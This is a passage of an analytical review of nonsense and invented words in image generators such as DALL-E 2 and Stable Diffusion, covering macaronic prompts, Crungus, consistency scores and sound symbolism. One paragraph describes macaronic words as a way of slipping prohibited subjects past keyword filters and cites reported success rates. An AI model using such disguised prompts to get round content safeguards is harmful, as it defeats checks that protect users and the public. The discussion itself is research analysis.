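OpenAI does not seem to have planned this ability. Eggers (2022), in *Not All Artists Speak English*, called such language skills "coincidental", a by-product of captions from the internet. She wrote 50 English prompts for DALL-E 2, had a native speaker translate them into Portuguese, and made 400 pictures in all. The English and Portuguese pictures had an average similarity of 0.83, but 165 survey respondents judged the English ones more accurate overall.

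DALL-E 2 attached colours to the wrong objects far more often in Portuguese. When given "um desenho a lápis" ("a pencil drawing"), it mostly produced realistic pictures with stray pencils or drawings in them. It had apparently learned the nouns better than the phrase. A macaronic prompt needs only the nouns, because the rest of the sentence can be in ordinary English.

Newer generators vary in how well they handle languages other than English. *NeoBabel* (2025) reports scores for Show-o, a generator designed only for English, on a test of whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours and positions: 0.67 in English, 0.32 in French, 0.22 in Dutch, 0.10 in Chinese and 0.04 in Hindi. But in *WeGenBench* (2026), which tests current generators in English and Chinese, Chinese prompts scored only 0.4 to 5.0 points lower on average. Designers of macaronic words may therefore have more languages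 to draw on than Millière had. However, in preliminary tests for *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), generators with downloadable weights still followed Hindi and Thai prompts less reliably than English and Chinese ones.

### Words that only look the part

Evocative prompts can be made without translating any words. Millière invented two-part names modeled on the Latin names of species, and DALL-E 2 generated images of living things from them. Hilton had suspected that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" worked in a similar way. Species names are easy to imitate because a few endings occur often. The ending "-ensis", for instance, usually means that a species comes from a particular place, as in *Branta canadensis*, the Canada goose. Captions for photographs of animals and plants often include the scientific name, so a text encoder could learn to associate these endings with wildlife in general.

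Geigle and colleagues' results fit this idea. The CLIP model that got 4% with Finnish labels got 11% with Latin ones, even though people rarely caption photographs in Latin. The Latin test was easier because it had 276 labels, against 973 for Finnish, but random guessing would still have been right less than 0.4% of the time.

Millière did the same with invented names for drugs and places. A place name also provides a hint through the language it appears to come from. Eggers noticed that a Portuguese prompt for a street scene produced Portuguese-looking buildings, while the English version produced American ones, though neither version mentioned a country.

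Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, studied this effect in seven generators. They wrote prompts such as "a photo of a German person" for 171 cultural identities, had native speakers translate them into 13 languages, and compared each picture with two averages. One was the average picture for the culture named in the prompt, and the other was the average picture for the language of the prompt. With $e$ for the picture's embedding, the score is

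$$\text{SoS}=\cos(\text{culture average},e)-\cos(\text{language average},e)$$

A negative score means the picture follows the prompt's language more than its meaning. Six of the seven generators had a negative average. Stable Diffusion drew trees in over 68% of the pictures it made from Finnish prompts, although every prompt asked for a person. Scores for houses, tested in seven languages, closely tracked the scores for people.

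Holtermann and colleagues used real sentences in their main experiment, so their study doesn't test invented names. That experiment also used a single seed, but the seed was the same for every language, so it can't explain the differences between languages. If a generator draws a snowy forest because the text looks Finnish, it could plausibly do much the same for an invented village name that looks Finnish.

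An evocative mock-Latin name may produce an animal, but on its own it gives the designer little control over which one. Millière made these names more specific by adding pieces of real words, as in "watosus swimensis". The first word combines the start of "water" with a Latin ending that means "full of", and the second joins "swim" to "-ensis". The endings suggest a species, and the English pieces suggest that it lives in water. A reader can recognize both hints, so this kind of hybrid hides its meaning less than a code would.

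### Portmanteaus

Millière also considers portmanteaus, which join parts of two words in one language, as "brunch" joins "breakfast" and "lunch". They look like macaronic prompts, but their pieces usually mean different things. All four pieces of the macaronic prompt "uccoisegeljaros" come from words for birds, so the generator has only one subject to depict. A portmanteau works only if the image shows two subjects at once.

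Stable Diffusion can often show two things in one picture when their embeddings are mixed in the right proportion. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) took pairs of ordinary nouns and gave the model a weighted average of each pair's embeddings. They made ten pictures per pair and counted a blend when at least two of them showed both things. An equal mixture produced a blend for 62% of pairs. When one noun had a tenth of the weight, the figure was 14% or 26%, depending on which noun it was.

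The blends took two forms. Stable Diffusion drew a calf in a cave for "calf" and "cave", and an armoured spider for "armour" and "spider". However, Matsuhira and colleagues mixed the embeddings directly, which nobody can do by typing a word into a prompt box. The embedding of a typed portmanteau could be near the midpoint between its two source words, near one of them, or somewhere else. *Kiki or Bouba?* (2023) mainly studies sound symbolism, the link between how words sound and what they suggest, but it does include made-up words that resemble English ones and produced pictures reminiscent of real objects.

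### Precision, reliability and disguise

A macaronic word is a better choice for someone who wants a rabbit, because a mock-Latin name will probably give some other animal. But the designer of a macaronic word has to look up translations and may have to try several combinations, while an evocative name needs only a suitable ending.

Millière describes both kinds of word as robust, but a mock-Latin name succeeds if the picture shows almost any living thing, while "coniglapkaninc" succeeds only if it shows a rabbit. A success rate of nine in ten would therefore be much more impressive for the rabbit word. It is also harder to distinguish the effect of an evocative word from the images the generator produces by default.

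People can guess an evocative word's meaning fairly easily, because they also know the endings that steer the generator. Whether they can guess a macaronic word depends on which languages they know. Someone who knows French, German and Italian could probably work out "coniglapkaninc" after a minute, but someone who knows only English would have little to go on. This makes macaronic prompts the better example of an adversarial attack, though some are easier to guess than others. Millière's word for a lizard, "eidelucertlagarzard", takes its ending from the French "lézard", which shares its last four letters with the English "lizard".

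### Putting the words into sentences

Millière also used his made-up words in English sentences. "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling" produced pictures of a lizard eating a butterfly. This goes further than Daras and Dimakis's example of birds eating bugs because he chose the meaning of both words before he saw the pictures.

The scene has the same weakness, though, because lizards commonly eat insects, even if a butterfly is more specific than "bugs". His prompt "A farpapmaripterling lands on a feuerpompbomber" is a harder test. Its last word combines parts of German, French and Spanish words for a firefighter. Few photographs show butterflies on firefighters, so a correct picture is good evidence that both made-up words had an effect.

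Such sentences should also be compared with plain English, which Daras and Dimakis did not do. On GenEval, a standard English test included in *NeoBabel*, DALL-E 2 scored 0.98 for drawing one requested object, 0.66 for two, and 0.10 for putting objects in the right positions. If a lizard and a butterfly appeared together in 60% of pictures, the made-up words would be working about as well as real ones.

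Failure with a single word is a more useful warning about how a full prompt will turn out. Saxon and Wang tried two prompts, "a bird using a keyboard in the snow" and "a dog made of fire standing on the moon", in English, Spanish and Japanese. When a generator couldn't draw one of the nouns alone in a language, it couldn't draw the full scene correctly in that language either. The result is plausible, though they used only two scenes. A designer should check that "feuerpompbomber" gives firefighters on its own before adding the butterfly.

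### Examples without success rates

Millière states that he didn't cherry-pick his sample pictures, so a reader can take the samples for a given word as typical. This is an improvement on the pictures that circulated on Twitter, but it doesn't show how he chose the words. A researcher could try ten macaronic words for "rabbit", keep the one that works, and then show an unselected sample of its pictures. Readers couldn't learn from those pictures how often a newly designed word succeeds.

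Small sets of pictures can also fail to reveal a fairly high failure rate. A word that gives the right subject 70% of the time would still produce four correct pictures in a row about a quarter of the time. Millière's conclusion that people can craft such strings for "virtually any subject as needed" therefore goes beyond his evidence. His description of his own experiments as preliminary seems more accurate.

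In a stronger test, a researcher would choose a hundred nouns in advance, build one word for each by a fixed rule, and make ten pictures from every word. Saxon and Wang's score could then measure how closely the pictures for "uccoisegeljaros" match those for "birds", with the real foreign words for comparison. As a control, the test should also include jumbled words that combine pieces with unrelated meanings. When Holtermann and colleagues prompted the generator Kandinsky 3 in several languages that it apparently handled poorly, descriptions of the pictures often included "butterflies" and "dreamlike". A made-up word for butterflies could therefore seem to work on that model without having any effect of its own. The same explanation is unlikely for DALL-E 2, given its pictures of cliffs and rabbits, but Millière's words had different effects in DALL-E mini, a smaller generator.

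A keyword filter may not recognise a newly made-up word. Millière warned in Discover Magazine that macaronic prompts could offer an "easy and seemingly reliable" way around such filters, and he proposed checking the finished pictures as one defence. He didn't try to produce harmful pictures or test his words against a filter that blocked their plain English equivalents. His tests with birds and butterflies can show that DALL-E 2 draws what a disguised word stands for, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards would have stopped a prohibited subject at some other stage. *MacPrompt* (2026) later tested macaronic words for prohibited subjects on other generators and reported success rates of at least 90% in two categories.

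## How consistent are nonsense words when they are measured?

A few weeks after Daras announced his "secret language", another made-up word spread on Twitter. In June 2022 the voice actor Guy Kelly typed "Crungus" into DALL-E mini, a free image generator, and got pictures of a hairy, monstrous humanoid. Analytics Insight's *Google’s AI Finds the Scary ‘Crungus’ that Humans are Yet to Discover* quotes his post: "And they are all SO similar". Other people who typed the word or variations on it reportedly got the same monster.

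DALL-E mini isn't a Google model, despite that headline. *Composition and Deformance* (Wu and Smith, 2023) describes it as an open-source alternative to OpenAI's original DALL-E, with 0.4 billion parameters compared with 12 billion. It is also a different model from DALL-E 2, so Crungus isn't part of the vocabulary that Daras and Dimakis reported.

Kelly said he had made up the word "crungus", according to TweakTown's *AI creates images of new horrifying demon*. He may well have come up with it independently, but it was already online before DALL-E mini drew it. Analytics Insight searched for it on Google and found it defined as the crud and fungus that collects under very long fingernails. That definition doesn't describe a monster, and finding it doesn't mean that any training picture had "crungus" in its caption.

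The evidence from other generators is thin. In the forum thread *Help me understand "Crungus" and "Loab"*, one user reports typing "crungus, artstation" into Stable Diffusion. The pictures showed a kind of creepy monster, but none looked like the ones in the press. ArtStation is a website full of fantasy art, so including its name in the prompt may have made the pictures creepier.

None of these reports includes a count. "So similar" could describe nine pictures from one batch or hundreds from different users, and nobody generated images from other nonsense words for comparison. In February 2026, Fraser tried to measure what Kelly had noticed, in the experiment that "crashax" comes from.

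### How the score works

Fraser suspected that Crungus worked because of its sound clusters. English has many clusters, called phonesthemes, that recur in words with related meanings, such as "gl-" in "glow", "gleam" and "glitter". To test the idea, Fraser combined ten openings (such as "cr-" and "sn-"), ten middles ("-ung-", "-udge-") and eight endings ("-us", "-oid"), and kept 200 results that had five to nine letters and were not in an English dictionary. Fraser compared these with 100 random pronounceable strings, 50 unpronounceable strings of consonants, and four words with a known subject ("goblin", "fungus", "mushroom" and "crungus" itself).

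Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew each of the 354 strings from the same sixteen seeds, which gave 5,664 pictures. CLIP's image encoder turned each picture into an embedding, and Fraser then looked for its nearest neighbour, the picture with the highest cosine similarity among the other 5,663. A string's Purity@1 is the share of its pictures whose nearest neighbour comes from the same string:

$$\text{Purity@1}(S)=\frac{\text{number of pictures from } S \text{ whose nearest neighbour is also from } S}{16}$$

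A string's score is the share of its sixteen pictures whose nearest neighbour is another picture from the same string. If six pictures meet this condition, the score is 6/16 = 0.375.

Default images can't inflate this score, because their nearest neighbours could come from any of the strings that produce them. But a string that produced eight dune buggies and eight teapots would still score 1 if no other string's pictures were closer, so somebody has to look at the pictures to see whether they share a subject. And a string with an obvious subject can score badly if another string in the experiment has the same subject, because the nearest neighbours of one string's pictures may then come from the other string.

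A word with a perfectly good meaning can get a middling score, as the four known words show. Fraser gives only their mean (0.672), median (0.688) and standard deviation (0.320), and reports that "mushroom" alone scored 1. Every score is a multiple of 1/16, and only one set of four fits those figures: 1, 0.875, 0.5 and 0.3125. The three lower scores belong to "crungus", "goblin" and "fungus" in some order. "Crungus" therefore scored at most 0.875 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and at least one of the two real words scored 0.5 or less. "Fungus" may have scored lower because some of its images' neighbours were "mushroom" images.

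### Three kinds of nonsense

The table shows how the made-up strings scored.

| Kind of string | Examples | Number | Mean | Median | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from sound clusters | crashax, snudgeoid | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 7 |
| Random, pronounceable | diwoz, ramum | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 | 2 |
| Consonants only | nkblq, zyqqkc | 50 | 0.141 | 0 | 1 |

If strings had no influence on the pictures, any of the other 5,663 pictures would be equally likely to be a picture's nearest neighbour. Fifteen of those come from the same string, so the chance level is

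$$\frac{15}{5663}\approx 0.0026$$

or about 0.3%. Even the consonant strings average more than fifty times that. The true chance level is probably lower still, because all strings share the same seeds. Two strings with no effect start from identical noise at seed 1000, and their pictures from that seed should resemble each other more than either resembles a picture from seed 1001.

The average for the consonant strings obscures how much they differ. Their median is zero, so at least 26 of the 50 had no picture whose nearest neighbour came from the same string. Those scores are consistent with no effect, since a string at chance level would score zero about 96 times in 100. The remaining strings, 24 at most, must average at least 0.29 to produce the overall average. So some unpronounceable strings do steer Stable Diffusion towards pictures of their own, but most appear to do very little.

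The gap between the sound-cluster words and the random pronounceable strings is 0.162. Fraser calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 100,000 experiments if the two groups did not differ (p = 0.00001). The gap is moderate, at 0.55 times the typical spread of scores within a group (Cohen's d). If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen sound-cluster word would score higher than a random string about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

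The gap between the random pronounceable strings and the consonant strings is 0.068 (p = 0.158), with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.16. The upper end of that interval is as large as the gap cited as evidence for the effect of sound clusters. With only 50 consonant strings, the experiment couldn't rule out a sizeable effect of pronounceability, so Fraser's conclusion that pronounceability alone doesn't produce coherent pictures is too strong.

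### Were sound clusters the only difference?

The 200 constructed words differ systematically from the 100 random ones in at least two ways besides the sound clusters, though Fraser writes that the clusters are the only systematic difference.

The random strings follow patterns of three to five letters, while the constructed words have five to nine. A longer string often splits into more tokens, which gives the text encoder more chances to pick up an association. Random strings as long as the constructed words would have made a fairer comparison.

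The other difference is that many of the constructed words contain a whole English word. The dictionary check removed a candidate only if the complete string was a word. But of the hundred combinations of ten openings and ten middles, at least 25 are already English words before an ending is added, including "sloth", "skunk", "broom", "sludge", "glob" and "thrash". A string such as "skunkoid" would pass the check, yet it could plausibly produce images of skunks because it contains "skunk".

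The perfect scores suggest that containing a whole English word helped. Seven constructed words scored 1, and five of them begin with an English word: "drudgea", "crashor", "crashax", "broomix" and "groomus". If about a quarter of the 200 candidates began that way, about two of the seven would be expected to, and five or more would do so by chance only about once in eighty tries, though the true share may differ somewhat from a quarter. Some of the advantage of the sound-cluster words may therefore come from the English words they contain. Fraser could measure how much from the existing 5,664 pictures by comparing the average scores of candidates that contain a whole word with those that don't.

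The scores for individual clusters are harder to draw conclusions from. Words starting with "cr-" averaged 0.473, the highest of the ten openings, and words starting with "gl-" averaged 0.273, the lowest. Fraser points out that Crungus starts with "cr-", but so does "crash". Each average is based on only about twenty words, which makes it uncertain by about ±0.13, and some opening would rank first even if the differences were due to chance. Among the endings, Fraser calls "-ix", familiar from the comic-book hero Asterix, arguably the strongest sound cluster of all. Yet the 25 words ending in "-ix" averaged 0.295, the lowest of the eight endings.

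### The three "confirmed" inventions

A perfect score could mean that Stable Diffusion had put a new subject together from fragments, or that it had learned the word in training. To tell these apart, Fraser searched the web for each string with a perfect score and threw out any that matched something real. The table shows the decisions for the seven constructed words.

| String | Pictures | Real word inside | Decision |
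|---|---|---|---|
| drudgea | news and media | drudge (also the Drudge Report, a news site) | rejected |
| crashor | not described | crash | rejected |
| groomus | weddings and grooming | groom | rejected |
| skogum | forests | skog (Swedish for "forest") | rejected |
| crashax | dune buggies | crash | accepted |
| broomix | a character in the style of French and Belgian comics | broom | accepted |
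| snudgeoid | robots | nudge | accepted |

Fraser calls the last three "confirmed cryptids", after creatures such as Bigfoot that people report but zoologists have never found.

Fraser's decisions about which words to reject are inconsistent. Fraser rejected "crashor" because "crash" is an English word and "-or" is an ending, and "groomus" because "groom" is a word and "-us" makes it look Latin. The same reasoning would rule out "crashax" and "broomix", which are "crash" and "broom" with endings added. Fraser divides "crashax" into "cr-", "-ash-" and "-ax", so the word "crash" disappears, but "crashor" divides the same way. The paper itself lists "broom" as a component of "broomix" and explains the pictures by reference to witches, cleaning and Asterix.

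There is a case for keeping "crashax" and "broomix", because the real word inside each explains only part of the picture. A dune buggy is not a crash, and a broom doesn't ordinarily look like a comic-book Gaul. The same argument would apply to "groomus". One check would be to draw "a crash" and "a broom" from the same sixteen seeds and compare the pictures with those for "crashax" and "broomix". Neither real word was among the 354 strings.

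Only "snudgeoid" passes Fraser's own rule. It contains "nudge", but not at the start, and a nudge has little to do with robots. Its ending seems to matter more, because English has "android" and "humanoid", but it can't be the whole explanation. Twenty-six of the constructed words end in "-oid", and if they all produced the same robots, each word's images would have neighbours from the other words. "Snudgeoid" still scored 1, so its robots must differ from what the other 25 produced. One unexplained word in 200 is a much smaller result than the paper claims, but it is still interesting.

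Fraser calls the consonant string with a perfect score, "wtxmtb", a likely artefact of CLIP's tokenizer, and adds that one spurious hit among fifty is to be expected at a rate of 2%. But the 2% is calculated from that same hit, so it can't explain it. At the chance level of 0.3% per picture, the odds of all sixteen pictures matching by luck are around one in 10<sup>41</sup>. Something other than a suggestive English sound makes the pictures for "wtxmtb" alike. Its tokens may happen to lead to one subject, as Fraser suggests, but then the same could be true of "snudgeoid".

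### Made-up words that turn out to be real

Both random strings with perfect scores were real words. "Gopis" are the milkmaids devoted to Krishna in Hindu tradition, a favourite subject of South Asian painting. "Coxen" is part of the name of Coxen's fig parrot, an endangered Australian bird. Although a program had generated both strings at random, Stable Diffusion evidently associated them with images. "Skogum" is a similar case. Fraser attributes the forests it produces to the Swedish "skog", but the whole string is also a form of the Icelandic word for "forests", apart from a missing accent.

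It is hard to avoid inventing a word that already exists. A five-letter string that alternates consonants and vowels is quite likely to be a word, a surname or the name of a village somewhere, and the training captions come from all over the internet. No one knows more than a small part of that material, so a word can be nonsense to a whole group of people and still appear in the captions of hundreds of training pictures.

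Fraser's search was useful because without it "gopis" might have entered the literature as a discovery. But it covered only the strings with perfect scores, so other obscure words could be among the random strings that scored 0.6 or 0.8. Such words would raise the random group's average, so the advantage of the sound clusters could be larger than it looks. Fraser also built the strings, proposed the theory and decided which hits to reject, with no second judge. Fraser found no Google results for "snudgeoid" or "crashax", but concedes that somebody could have used either word in one of the billions of captions behind Stable Diffusion 1.5. All the results come from that one model, which was released in 2022 and uses an encoder from 2021.

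### How easy is it to find a word that works?

Two of the 100 random strings, or 2%, looked perfectly consistent. If that rate holds in general, a person who tries 50 random strings will find at least one with a probability of

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64$$

or about 64%. Ten tries give an 18% chance and a hundred give 87%. Two hits are a shaky basis for a rate, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Over that range, the chance of success in 50 tries runs from 11% to 97%.

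So someone typing in strings for an evening could well find one that produces pictures of the same thing every time, and no theory of hidden words would be needed to explain it. Daras and Dimakis found their strings by trial and error in 2022. Crungus came out of a larger search, because people all over Twitter were typing odd words into DALL-E mini that summer, and presumably only the striking results spread. A single success is therefore very weak evidence of how often made-up words work. Fraser's averages are more informative because they include every string that failed.

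Judging from "gopis" and "coxen", a perfectly consistent string is most likely a real word. None of the 100 random strings was both perfectly consistent and, as far as Fraser could tell, meaningless. The true rate of such strings is therefore probably below about 3%, and it could be far lower.

Selection explains how somebody came across the word, but not why sixteen pictures from sixteen seeds agree. It does tend to inflate the scores of the words selected, however. Suppose each picture from a string has a 90% chance of matching another picture from that string. If the pictures behave independently, the string will score a perfect 16 out of 16 about 18% of the time, and anyone who picks out the perfect scorers will overestimate its consistency. Testing the selected strings again with new seeds would correct for this, but Fraser reports no such rerun.

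### Other ways of measuring

Wu and Smith had already measured how consistently DALL-E mini, the generator that drew Crungus, draws real words. They took the words from a database of 4,828 English words that people had rated for imageability, meaning how easily a word calls up a mental picture. "Banana" rates high and "gratitude" low. They had DALL-E mini make up to sixteen pictures for each word, then averaged the cosine similarity of every pair of pictures (120 pairs for sixteen pictures).

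Average consistency rose with the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The ratings account for about 18% of the variation in consistency. Words that people find hard to picture tended to give more varied images, even when their meaning is familiar, as with "gratitude". A made-up word that produces a mixture of subjects may therefore still influence the generator, as an abstract noun does.

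Unlike Purity@1, average similarity makes a string with no effect look very consistent if the generator falls back on one default image. On the other hand, the average doesn't depend on which other strings are in the experiment, so including "mushroom" can't lower the score for "fungus". The two measures also use different networks to compare images. Wu and Smith used ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, while Fraser used CLIP, which also supplies the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It would be useful to know whether "snudgeoid" scores as well when the images are compared with a network unrelated to CLIP.

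Wu and Smith also tested nonsense made of ordinary words in the wrong order, rather than the jumbled fragments that form a made-up word. When they randomly shuffled the words in each of 5,000 picture captions from the internet, the average similarity of the pictures fell by 9.4%. Reversing the word order lowered it by only 0.9%, and for sentences from news articles neither change lowered it by as much as 1%. DALL-E mini evidently draws fairly consistent pictures from jumbled sentences, as long as the words themselves are intact.

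Few researchers have measured made-up words in bulk. In their study of blending, Matsuhira and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate ten pictures for each of 242 English-looking nonsense words. They tested whether the pictures would show things with similar-sounding names, such as a brain or a bone for "broin". For 88% to 96% of the nonsense words, depending on the technical variant, at least two of the ten pictures showed the subject of the nearest real word. The subject of the second-nearest word appeared for 62% to 87%.

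These percentages aren't comparable to Fraser's averages because they measure something else. Two pictures out of ten is a low threshold, and Matsuhira and colleagues note that their detector tends to find subjects in abstract pictures that don't contain them. More importantly, they had replaced Stable Diffusion's text encoder with one designed to use pronunciation to place a nonsense word near words that sound like it. They also left out 28 strings that were not roughly midway between two real words. Their results show that the new encoder works as intended, but not how the ordinary encoder handles "broin". One of their three illustrated examples, "calve", is a real verb for a cow giving birth, so it was always likely to succeed with a calf as one of its two expected subjects.

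Matsuhira, Hirayama and colleagues (2023) built the pronunciation encoder in *IPA-CLIP* because CLIP's own text encoder handles nonsense words differently from people. An English speaker who hears "Britch" may think of a bridge, they suggest, but CLIP works from written fragments and ignores sound. In their tests, the pronunciation encoder treated nonsense words more according to their sound than CLIP's text encoder did. *Nonword-to-Image Generation Considering Perceptual Association of Phonetically Similar Words* (2023) found that images generated with the sound-based method matched human expectations better than those from a conventional generator. Neither Purity@1 nor average similarity would detect that difference, because a generator can draw the same thing for a made-up word every time without drawing what a person would expect.

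## Why does a given string produce a given picture?

An image generator draws something for every string. Researchers have suggested four reasons why it draws a particular thing, such as robots for "snudgeoid" or birds for "Apoploe vesrreaitais". The string may contain fragments of real words, or letters that go with certain shapes. Its embedding may lie between two concepts, so the generator mixes them. Or the embedding may lie near a concept by accident, for no reason a person could see in the spelling.

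### Fragments of real words

Millière looked at how CLIP's tokenizer splits "Apoploe vesrreaitais" and noticed that the first two fragments, "apo" and "plo", also begin the scientific names of two bird families, Apodidae (swifts) and Ploceidae (weavers). If CLIP's training data included enough photographs with these names in their captions, the fragments could shift the string's embedding towards birds. Millière suggested that this at least partly explains why the string produces pictures of birds. Daras and Dimakis had also considered whether their strings were misspelled words from other languages, but found no examples.

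Two neighbouring fragments that both point to birds are less likely to be a coincidence than one. However, Millière proposed the explanation after seeing the pictures, and there are so many scientific names that matches like this are easy to find. "Apo" also begins Apoidea (bees and some wasps), Apocynaceae (a plant family) and Apodemus (a genus of mice), though CLIP may split some of these names differently. The string did sometimes produce flying insects, and if it had produced bees, Apoidea would have looked like the explanation. Millière doesn't offer a similar derivation for the strings that produced seafood or vegetables.

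Macaronic words are better evidence that word fragments produce the picture, because the designer chooses the fragments before seeing any pictures. These words can work even when the fragments don't line up with CLIP's tokens, which suggests that the encoder doesn't simply link each token to a subject. CLIP's layers combine information from neighbouring tokens, and captions from the internet contain many misspellings, so the encoder may have learned to represent an altered word similarly to the original.

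In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Morris Alper and Hadar Averbuch-Elor of Tel Aviv University looked for the English words that some made-up words and their pictures resembled, such as "doughnut" for "donudo". They found such matches by multiplying two scores. One was the CLIP similarity between a real word and the made-up word's pictures. The other was the similarity in spelling:

$$s_{\text{text}}=1-\frac{d}{m}$$

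Here $d$ is the number of letters to insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other, and $m$ is the length of the longer word. Turning "donudo" into "doughnut" takes five changes, and "doughnut" has eight letters, so the score is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. The search covered about 8,300 common English words and kept the one with the highest product. It would return a best match for any string, so a few striking examples can't show how often spelling determines the subject.

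### What happens when one letter changes

Removing a letter can change a string's tokens in a fairly local way. The four merges in the earlier example from Sennrich and colleagues split "lower" into "low" and "er". The same merges give these results when one letter is missing:

| Letter removed | String | Tokens | Original token that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | ower | o, w, er | er |
| o | lwer | l, w, er | er |
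| w | loer | lo, er | er |
| e | lowr | low, r | low |
| r | lowe | low, e | low |

Each deletion destroys one of the two tokens and leaves the other intact, so if fragments determine the picture, the effect of removing a letter should depend on where the letter was. Deleting the first "o" of "Apoploe" should considerably weaken the string's association with birds, while deleting a letter near the end of "vesrreaitais" might make little difference.

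The token explanation predicts that deleting characters from a string will damage the picture in specific ways. The Conversation treated such damage as a sign that tokens were not the whole explanation, but its article gives no examples or counts, so we can't tell from it whether the damage matched the token fragments.

### Letters that suggest shapes

A word such as "kitaki" has no obvious source in English, but people may still feel that it suits a spiky object. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described this kind of sound symbolism in 1929, using a jagged shape and a rounded one, and the names "takete" and "maluma". In a later version with the names "kiki" and "bouba", 95% of people called the jagged shape "kiki", according to *What does Kiki look like?* (Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven, 2024).

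Alper and Averbuch-Elor tested whether CLIP and Stable Diffusion make the same association. They chose p, t, k, s, h, x, e and i as sharp letters and b, d, g, m, n, l, o and u as round ones, based on the sounds the letters usually stand for. The letter "a" could appear in either group. Each made-up word had three syllables, the last repeating the first, as in "kitaki" and "bodubo". Six consonants and three vowels give 18 syllables, so each group contained 18 × 18 = 324 words.

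To measure sharpness, they took ten adjectives such as "spiky" and "jagged" and ten such as "plump" and "circular". They put each adjective in the phrase "a 3D rendering of a ... object" and computed its CLIP embedding. Subtracting the sum of the round embeddings from the sum of the sharp ones gave a direction in the embedding space. A word's score, $\gamma_w$, shows how far its own embedding points in that direction:

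$$w_{\text{adj}}=\sum_{a\in\text{sharp}}\hat w_a-\sum_{a\in\text{round}}\hat w_a,\qquad \gamma_w=\hat v_w\cdot\hat w_{\text{adj}}$$

The hats mean that every embedding has been scaled to length 1. For CLIP, $v_w$ is the embedding of a phrase containing the made-up word. For Stable Diffusion, it is the average embedding of 50 pictures generated from that phrase.

The table shows how often a randomly chosen sharp word scored higher than a randomly chosen round word. Guessing would give 50%.

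| Model | What the score is based on | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | text | 77% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 50 pictures per word | 74% |
| DeepFloyd-IF, GALIP and Kandinsky (other generators) | one picture per word | 63%, 62% and 59% |
| two larger text-only encoders | text | 76% and 74% |
| two smaller text-only encoders | text | 53% and 50% |

The three other generators may have scored lower partly because one picture is a noisier measure than the average of 50.

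The effect on Stable Diffusion's pictures is real but small. Alper and Averbuch-Elor counted corners with a standard image-analysis program that doesn't depend on CLIP. Pictures from sharp words had 12.75 corners on average, compared with 11.47 for round words. With 32,400 pictures, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But judging from the reported test statistic, and assuming the counts roughly follow bell curves, a picture from a sharp word would have more corners than one from a round word only about 54% of the time.

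People also found the difference hard to see. Participants matching pictures to the words "kiki" and "bouba" were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For other pairs of made-up words, they were right 55% of the time. The researchers also fitted a statistical model and reported overall success probabilities of 89% and 78%, which are hard to reconcile with the raw results. The model has a separate term for each question, so these probabilities may describe a single reference question instead of the average. The raw percentages therefore seem the safer guide.

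"Kiki" and "bouba" are unreliable examples. When Alper and Averbuch-Elor ranked all their words by CLIP score, "kiki" came 52 percentage points above "bouba" with the main prompt. With other prompts, the gap ranged from 67 points in the expected direction to 35 points in the opposite direction. The result for the full set of words varied less, from 75% to 84%. So letters have a fairly stable effect on average, but it may not show in a given word.

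They also ranked individual letters by the average score of the words with that letter in the first syllable, and the ranking separated the sharp letters from the round ones almost perfectly. The experiment can't show that each letter has its own effect, though, because no word contained letters from both groups. If "x" alone made words seem sharp, it would also raise the averages for "k" and "p", since only words from the sharp group contain an "x". Mixed words such as "kiduki" would have helped to separate the effects of individual letters.

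Stable Diffusion probably did not learn the effect from text about it. Alper and Averbuch-Elor searched about two billion captions from the collection its training data came from and found only 12 that mentioned both "kiki" and "bouba".

### Why other tests found little or nothing

Verhoef and colleagues tested the reverse direction, from pictures to names. They used 17 pairs of abstract shapes, one jagged and one curved in each pair, and measured the probability that models assigned to various made-up names. Two models that link images and text, BLIP2 and ViLT, showed no kiki-bouba effect. CLIP showed one when the researchers looked only at its top-ranked syllable for each shape, but not when they used its probabilities for all 36 syllables.

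OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o also chose single syllables in the expected way, but not two-syllable words. It gave the name "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, 12 times for jagged shapes and 13 times for curved ones. (There should have been 34 trials, but OpenAI's safety system rejected one of the jagged shapes.)

*Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef, 2025) followed this up with a stricter test of two versions of CLIP. A model got credit only if it matched both the jagged and the curved shape in a pair. Both versions did this about 80% of the time with ordinary adjectives, but mostly performed at chance level with made-up words, including words built by Alper and Averbuch-Elor's recipe. The researchers also found that the parts of a picture that contributed most to CLIP's output were usually the centre of a shape or the background, and seldom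 the shape's edges. *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* (2024) repeated the kiki-bouba task with several models and likewise found that their agreement with people varied.

The studies' conflicting results can all be correct because the tests differed. Alper and Averbuch-Elor's CLIP test compares text with text, so it only requires "kitaki" to have an embedding like that of "spiky". The two larger text-only encoders did about as well as CLIP, which suggests that a model can learn this similarity from language alone. The later studies required CLIP to match a made-up word to the outline of an unfamiliar shape. This task is harder, and it can miss a small effect if CLIP tends to match the same few names to every shape, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues found it did.

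The corner counts are the more relevant evidence for explaining generated pictures, and they show a slight tendency. That tendency could help make a made-up object spikier or rounder, but it can't explain why "Apoploe vesrreaitais" gives birds.

### Do the models respond to sound?

CLIP's text encoder receives no sound, so it can only learn which spellings go with which pictures, but spelling still carries information about pronunciation. An encoder that learns the meanings of the many English words like "crush", "crunch" and "crackle" could also learn to associate their shared letters with those meanings. Alper and Averbuch-Elor leave open whether the models learned such links between letters and shapes or something deeper about sound.

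A silent letter would help tell these possibilities apart. English readers would pronounce "knomo" and "nomo" the same way, but only "knomo" contains a "k". If "knomo" consistently produced sharper pictures, the encoder would be responding to spelling. One pair wouldn't be enough, because the two strings also have different tokens.

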